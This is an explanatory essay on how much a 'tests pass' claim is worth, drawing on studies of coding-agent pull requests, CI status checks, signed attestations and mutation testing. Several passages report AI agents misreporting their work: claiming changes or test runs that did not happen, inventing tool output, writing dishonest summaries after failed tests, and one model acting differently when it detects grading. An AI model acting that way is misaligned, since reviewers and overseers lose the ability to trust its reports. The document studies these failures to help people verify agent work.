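FaithDetector found 87 percent of the bad claims, and 91 percent of its warnings were right. Asking the same model the simple question about the same material found only 60 percent. One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down, but the code had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, which the simple question missed.

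Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from excessive strictness. In one case, an agent ran an installation command that normally creates a certain file, then reported that the file had been created. The researchers accepted this report, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked that the file existed.

The results are promising for a detector that only has to point a reviewer to suspicious claims. They may somewhat overstate how well it works, because the test covers only claims that the researchers had already extracted from the reports, so a false statement they overlooked does not count as a miss. Yang and colleagues also warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, and nobody has tested it on private company projects.

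### Pull requests written by agents

Many agents deliver their work as pull requests, which are easier to collect than sessions. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests. Its makers identified the agents by their account names, by labels and by information stored with the changes. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex wrote about two thirds of this subset.

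A pull request contains a description and the changes, but normally no log of what the agent ran before submitting it. Researchers can therefore check whether a test mentioned in the description exists, but not whether the agent ran it.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with changes in 23,247 pull requests written by coding agents. They scored each one on whether the description was long enough for the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. The score fell if a description mentioned new tests but no test file had changed.

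The score flagged 406 descriptions (1.7 percent) as clearly not matching the code. On 600 pull requests that the researchers had labelled by hand, however, it found only 55 percent of the clear mismatches, and 26 percent of its warnings were wrong.

Gong and colleagues also read 432 pull requests with full or partial mismatches. In 45 percent of them, and in 55 percent of those devoted to tests, the description claimed changes that were not there. These percentages cover only mismatched pull requests. Of all the pull requests about tests, only 1 percent had a clear mismatch.

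GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of clear mismatches, at 8.7 percent, and Devin the lowest, at 0.4 percent. Most of Copilot's mismatches were descriptions of changes that the pull request didn't contain. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty pull requests and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Some of these descriptions may therefore have been plans that the agent posted before doing the work, rather than false reports of finished work. Reviewers accepted 28 percent of the pull requests with clear mismatches and 80 percent of the others.

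*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,387 pull requests in which coding agents changed Java or Python production code, and found that 50.4 percent changed no tests. Such a pull request is a false report only if its description promised tests, and a small correction may not need a new one. Reviewers merged 77 percent of the pull requests without test changes and 62 percent of those with them, so leaving out tests evidently did little to prevent merging.

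Tests that do exist may check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2 percent of agents' changes to test files. For example, a test that calls `priceWithTax(100)` without comparing the result with 121 will pass whatever price the function returns, as long as it doesn't crash. An agent could truthfully report that it had added this test and that it passed.

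That figure does not show that agents write worse tests than people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared their tests directly and found that new tests in agent-supported pull requests checked a result more often than people's tests did. Agents changed existing tests less often than people, but they added or rewrote a check in 23.5 percent of the tests they modified, compared with 19.6 percent for people making edits of the same size. Modified tests lost all their checks in 0.79 percent of cases for agents and 0.49 percent for people, and most of these cases came from a few projects.

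Programs that look for missing tests can also be wrong. *VeeReview* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether each part of a pull request comes with matching evidence. The tool reported a module change without a matching unit test in 37.2 percent of the cases where that check applied. In an audit of its explanations, however, 21 of 77 statements that no test had been added conflicted with the list of changed files. A reviewer who relied on these explanations would sometimes wrongly conclude that an agent had added no tests.

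### What the laboratories disclose

Complaints that models invent actions predate these datasets. In April 2025, Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI's system card for o3, the document that describes the model's tests and risks, reports a related evaluation that used questions about people. In that evaluation, o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, and so more correct and more incorrect ones, but errors about people do not show how often a model invents a test run.

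Anthropic has since measured something closer to Transluce's finding. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how models responded to prompts that called for a tool they did not have. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8 percent of cases, compared with 26.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1 percent for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often made up a command and its output, as if they had run it. Mythos Preview more often said that it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

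The improvement is large, but coding agents can normally run commands, and the prompts describe an unusual situation in which the agent can't. An agent that can run tests has less reason to invent a result, though it has more opportunity to misread one.

Another Anthropic test measured how often models wrote dishonest summaries of coding sessions in which tests had failed. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commercial guide to those models' system card, reports a rate of 4.6 percent for Fable 5, compared with 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Of the rates given here, this one comes closest to measuring how often an agent saw test results and misreported them. It covers only sessions with failures, where the incentive to misreport is strongest, so it is not the share of all coding reports that are false.

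Both results come from the company that makes the models. Digital Applied also notes that, according to the card, Fable 5 behaves differently when it detects signs of being graded. If this also affects its summaries, the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 4.6 percent.

Newer models are not more honest in every respect. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. The pressure arises when a business uses the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, to tell the model to lie. A business could cause false reports about tests in the same way, though this is a different problem from a careless report after a failed test.

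Users also still complain about models that did well in laboratory tests. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of Anthropic's system card, concluded that the model's honesty had improved, especially when it works as an agent. In early June, *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) pointed to several public bug reports in which the same model had described output that no tool had produced. In one, this happened after a group of simultaneous commands was partly cancelled or seemed to return nothing, much like the sixteen empty answers in Transluce's example. Nobody has verified these reports, and they do not show how often the problem occurs, but it would be sensible to include missing output in future tests.

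### What can be compared with people

None of these studies checked human developers' reports against a full record of what they had run, so nobody can say whether agents make more false claims about tests than people do. Some kinds of failure allow a closer comparison than others.

When a person wrongly says that the tests passed, neither the IDE recordings nor the CI logs can show whether that person ran no test or misreported the result.

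Testing only an earlier version of the code is easier to compare between developers and agents, at least as behaviour. Researchers could use WatchDog's recordings and agents' logs to count how often each edits production code after the last test run and then stops. Neither the Delft group nor Yang and colleagues published such a count.

Pull requests allow the fairest comparison between what people and agents say, because both submit the same kinds of description and change. Gong and colleagues used a score that needs only the description and the change, so it would work just as well on pull requests written by people, but they applied it only to agents'.

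## How much a statement that code was tested should count

Suppose a reviewer receives a change to `priceWithTax` with the message "tests pass". She already has a rough idea how often this author tests changes before submitting them. She can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much the message should shift her estimate.

### Updating on the author's word

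Here, a change counts as tested if the project's tests passed on the version the author submitted. The odds of this are the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it didn't, so a 60 percent chance is odds of 60/40, or 1.5. After the author's statement, the odds become:

```
new odds = prior odds × (chance of the statement if the change is tested
                         / chance of the statement if it is untested)
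```

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists this odds form of the theorem among its rules of inference. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. According to the same encyclopedia's *Legal Probabilism*, likelihood ratios have become a common measure of how relevant a piece of evidence is at trial.

In an invented example, authors test 60 percent of their changes and write "tests pass" on 95 percent of those. They also write it on 50 percent of untested changes, out of habit or because they mean to run the tests later. Before reading the statement, the odds that a change was tested are 60 / 40, or 1.5. The statement raises them to 1.5 × 0.95 / 0.50 = 2.85, which is a probability of 2.85 / 3.85, or 74 percent. If authors wrote it on only 5 percent of untested changes, the odds would be 1.5 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 28.5, or 97 percent.

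The same calculation is easier to follow as a count of 100 changes:

| When authors write "tests pass" (invented) | Statements on the 60 tested changes | Statements on the 40 untested changes | Share of statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every change | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| On 95% of tested and 50% of untested changes | 57 | 20 | 74% |
| On 95% of tested and 5% of untested changes | 57 | 2 | 97% |

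When authors say they tested every change, the statement doesn't help a reviewer judge whether a particular change was tested. The likelihood ratio is 1, so her estimate that the change was tested stays at 60 percent. Most of these authors' statements are still true, so counting their true and false statements would make them look fairly honest.

A missing statement that code was tested can be stronger evidence than the statement itself. In the 74 percent example, authors omit the statement from 3 tested changes and 20 untested ones, so a change without it has a 13 percent chance of having been tested. The absence is strong evidence only if authors usually mention testing when they have done it.

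### Why the recorded figures do not fit the formula

The WatchDog results can't replace the invented numbers because they measure different things. The estimation gap concerns shares of working time, not whether a developer tested a particular change.

The claims about JUnit are closer, but Beller and colleagues checked them against any test activity in a project over weeks or months, so the share they confirmed doesn't measure how likely a developer is to write "tests pass" on one untested change. The share of sessions with a test run can't be used as the prior either, because a session may end without a submitted change.

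To measure how often developers say they tested code when they didn't, researchers would need a set of changes known to be untested and a record of what each developer wrote about them. The Delft group had neither. Dhuri had statements and test records for Claude Code and Codex CLI, but those agents ran the test suite in every step, so there were no untested steps in which to count false statements. The closest available figures are Anthropic's rates of dishonest summaries after failed tests, but they aren't an exact match, since a summary can be dishonest without claiming that the tests passed.

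The formula can therefore help people reason about a statement, but nobody can yet use it to calculate how far to trust developers in general. It does show that the 50 percent figure matters most. In the 74 percent example, cutting that figure to 5 raises the result by 23 points, while increasing the 95 percent to 100 raises it by only one.

### Five kinds of evidence

Better evidence of testing is useful mainly because it is harder to produce for an untested change.

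| Evidence | What it rules out | Cost | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Nothing for certain | A few seconds | The author may have run no tests, a few of them, or all of them on an earlier version |
| Pasted output | A run the author only assumed had happened, if the output is real | A minute for the author and the reader | The output may come from an earlier version or a few tests, and an author can alter or invent it |
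| Execution record | An invented run, and a run before the last edit if the record includes edits | Recording software, storage, reading time and some privacy | The recorder may miss work done elsewhere, and the run may cover only some tests |
| CI result for an exact version | A run on a different version, if the job really ran | Server time, waiting and upkeep | The job may skip tests, or the main code may have changed since |
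| Repeat run by the recipient | The need to believe the author about the result | Setup, machine time and the risk of running a stranger's code | The recipient's machine may differ from the one that will run the product |

Flaky tests can spoil all five, and so can tests too weak to fail.

Pasted output usually includes the number of tests run, so a reviewer who knows that the project has 300 can tell if the author ran only one. This matters because most test runs in the IDE contain a single test case. Someone who pastes invented output is being deliberately deceptive, whereas someone who types "tests pass" may just be careless. This distinction is less helpful with a language model, which can produce convincing output as easily as the words "tests pass".

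With an execution record, the reviewer can also check that the run came after the last edit, but somebody has to keep the record and share it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 scientific research systems, most of them built on language models. The makers of 83 percent had released the code, but only 38 percent had released the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) needed to reproduce a run. These are research systems, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary programming teams, but some developers do publish code without the evidence of what it did.

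### CI status checks

GitHub, where many projects store and review their code, shows CI results as status checks on a commit. A commit is a saved version of the project with its own identifier. If the author edits the code after a successful run, the edit goes into a new commit, which needs a new result. A project can also require certain checks to pass before anyone merges a change into a protected branch, such as the main version of its code.

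A successful check doesn't always mean that tests ran. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job has the status "Success" and doesn't block a merge, even if the project requires that check. Buildkite, which runs a CI service, used to report skipped builds as successes too, but switched to "error" because people could wrongly conclude that the tests had run and passed (*Skipped builds now use error for GitHub commit statuses*). CircleCI, a rival service, planned to report skipped jobs as successes, but decided not to report them to GitHub at all because a skipped job could otherwise let a change bypass a required check (*Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*).

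Anyone with permission to write to a GitHub project can also set the state of any of its checks without running anything. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that, to prevent this, the project can name the app it expects to report a required check. GitHub will then refuse the merge if the status comes from anyone else. By default, though, administrators can bypass these rules.

Even a genuine test result for the exact commit can be out of date by the time of the merge. Suppose an author changes `priceWithTax` on Monday and the tests pass. On Tuesday, a colleague changes the rest of the shop to store prices in cents instead of euros. The two edits touch different lines, so Git combines them without reporting a conflict, but the combined code is wrong and no test has run on it.

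GitHub's default "strict" setting for required checks catches such faults before the merge by requiring the author to update the change with the latest main version and run the checks again. The "loose" setting doesn't require the extra runs, but some faults will then appear only after the merge. GitHub (2016) introduced the loose setting because the extra runs were a burden for teams that merge many changes.

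If ten changes are ready at the same moment and the team merges them one at a time, the last nine each need at least one more CI run. Beller and colleagues give an average of 20 minutes for CI, so nine runs in sequence take three hours. GitHub offers a merge queue, which automatically tests each change together with the latest main version and the changes ahead of it, so authors don't have to update and wait.

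GitHub archives the data from checks after 400 days and deletes them ten days later, so a team that traces a fault to a two-year-old change will have the results only if it kept its own copy.

### Signed test results

A customer who downloads a finished program usually can't look at the project's CI server. A signed attestation is meant for people in this position. It is a statement in a standard format, with a cryptographic signature that lets the recipient check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. The in-toto framework supports such statements about how software is made.

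Its maintainers worked through an example in a guest post for SLSA (2023), a project that sets standards for the security of software builds. One of the statements in the example records a test run:

| Part of the statement | Contents in the example | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The identifier of a commit | Whether the run was on the right version |
| Configuration | A test settings file and its digest, a string computed from the contents | Whether someone has changed the test instructions |
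| Link | The address of the CI run | The full log, if the recipient has access |
| Result | Passed, with lists of passed, failed and doubtful tests | Which tests ran |

The list of passed tests has two entries, one for Linux and one for Windows. Each covers everything the settings file runs on that system, so the statement doesn't show whether 3 or 3,000 test cases ran. A project could list every test case by name, but the format apparently doesn't require this.

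The project's owners can also write a signed policy that names who may carry out each step and what must happen before a release, such as a successful test run and a review by two people. Software then checks the statements against the policy. The more flexible version of these policies was under development at the time of the post, and in-toto's maintainers still describe the framework as unfinished. *Attestation format*, documentation from the security company Xygeni, lists the format for test results as version 0.1, the same as in 2023.

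A signature doesn't make a statement true. GitHub's *actions/attest* signs assertions about a built file, but the assertions come from the workflow, the script that the CI server runs. One of GitHub's own examples signs an empty assertion, and the tool will also sign "passed" from a workflow that ran no tests. The recipient can find out which workflow produced the claim and hold its owners responsible, but still has to decide whether to trust them.

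GitHub's *Artifact attestations* points out that signing brings no security benefit unless somebody verifies the result. It recommends signing software that people will download and run, not frequent builds that are only for automated testing. That seems sensible, because a reviewer on the same project can open the CI log, so signing each small change would add work and very little evidence.

### Running the tests again

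A recipient who runs the tests no longer needs to know whether the author did. She also learns whether the code works on a second machine, which the author's result couldn't show. But flaky tests can still give a misleading result, both in a repeat run and in CI. Beller and colleagues cite a study of Travis CI that found 12.8 percent of tests were flaky, close to their own figure for the IDE.

Suppose a fault makes a test fail at random in one run out of ten. A single run will miss the fault 90 percent of the time, and even a recipient who runs the test twenty times has a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of missing it.

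### Tests that pass without checking much

All of this evidence concerns whether tests ran and passed. How much a pass is evidence that the code is correct depends on how thorough the tests are, and there are two common ways to measure that.

One is statement coverage, the share of statements that run during the tests. Here is a form of `priceWithTax` with a reduced rate for books:

```
int priceWithTax(int price, boolean isBook) {
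    int rate = 21;
    if (isBook) rate = 9;
    return price + price * rate / 100;
}
```

The function has four statements, counting `if (isBook)` and `rate = 9` separately. A test that calls it once for a book executes all four and reaches 100 percent coverage, even if the test never checks the returned price.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a fault. A tool makes a small change to the code, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and survives if they all pass. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

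Suppose the tool makes three mutants of `priceWithTax`, one that subtracts the tax instead of adding it, one that changes the rate of 21 to 22, and one that changes the rate of 9 to 10:

| Tests | Statement coverage | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Call the function for a book and a lamp, compare nothing | 100% | 0 of 3 |
| Check that a lamp at 100 costs 121 | 75% | 2 of 3 |
| Check that a lamp costs 121 and a book costs 109 | 100% | 3 of 3 |

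The tests with no comparisons have higher coverage than the single real check but would detect none of the three faults. An author could truthfully report that all tests pass with full coverage and prove it with a signed CI result.

Mutation testing is more informative but slow. A simple tool that makes 1,000 mutants and runs a five-second test suite on each takes 83 minutes. Some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can kill them, and the best possible score may be below 100 percent. A perfect score also doesn't show that the author understood the task. If the legal rate for books is 6 percent and the author believed it was 9, the last set of tests still kills every mutant.

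Beller and colleagues also found that around 40 percent of test cases in their Eclipse and Android Studio recordings never failed. They argue that such tests are less valuable, at least for finding bugs. But a test may never fail because nobody broke the code it checks, and only something like mutation testing can distinguish such a test from one that can't fail.

The odds formula also applies to the step from passing tests to correct code. In the *FeatureArc* benchmark, a pass on the agents' own tests multiplied the odds of correct code by only about 1.1, so even a reviewer certain that the agent had reported its test results truthfully would have learned very little about whether the code was correct.

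### When the author's word is enough

Repeating an author's tests is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes. In the invented case above, 26 percent of the changes marked "tests pass" are untested. If one in 20 of those untested changes has a fault the tests would have caught, repeating the tests would catch a fault in 1.3 percent of all the changes marked "tests pass". If a missed fault takes five hours to repair later, each repeat run saves an average of 3.9 minutes, which doesn't justify ten minutes of the reviewer's attention. If the repair takes 16 hours, the average saving is 12.5 minutes, which does justify it.

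If a project already has a fast CI server, checking that the tests pass takes the reviewer almost no time, so there is little reason to skip it. The case for accepting the author's word is stronger when the tests take hours or need equipment that only the author has.

A statement that code was tested should also count for more when the change can hardly break anything. GitHub lets authors in some projects skip the checks for a single commit, and gives the example of updating a README, the text file that introduces a project. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Changing a shop's tax rate from 21 to 12 alters two characters and makes nearly every price wrong.

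An author's record should also affect how much her statement counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes reductionism, the view that a hearer may believe a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. Past statements that someone checked against CI results provide such reasons, but the author's assurance that she always tests her code doesn't, because it is itself testimony.

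If a reviewer has checked 40 of an author's statements and found them all true, the author's rate of false statements is probably below 7 percent, because an author with that rate would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 40 checks. The reviewer should choose which statements to check at random and without warning, or she will learn only how the author behaves when expecting a check.

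An author's statement that code was tested can be reliable even if she sometimes makes it falsely, as long as she tests most of her changes. If she tests 95 percent of changes and writes "tests pass" on half of the untested ones, the statement is true 97 percent of the time. Her statement is then as reliable as that of the author in the earlier example who tested far less but rarely made a false claim.

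Authors can also report things no test log contains, such as "I tried the checkout by hand" or "I couldn't test refunds." Admitting a gap is especially useful because the reviewer then knows where to look, and the author gains nothing by inventing one.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no effort to make and that nobody can verify. They can still be informative if both sides want the same result. A colleague who will have to repair the checkout at night if it breaks has a good reason to be accurate about the tests. A contractor paid per accepted change has less reason to be accurate, so the reviewer might reasonably ask for the CI result.

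A coding agent's record of checked claims applies only to the model and harness that made them. Anthropic's models differed widely in how often they wrote dishonest summaries, which suggests that a reviewer should start checking again after an update, even if the product's name stays the same.
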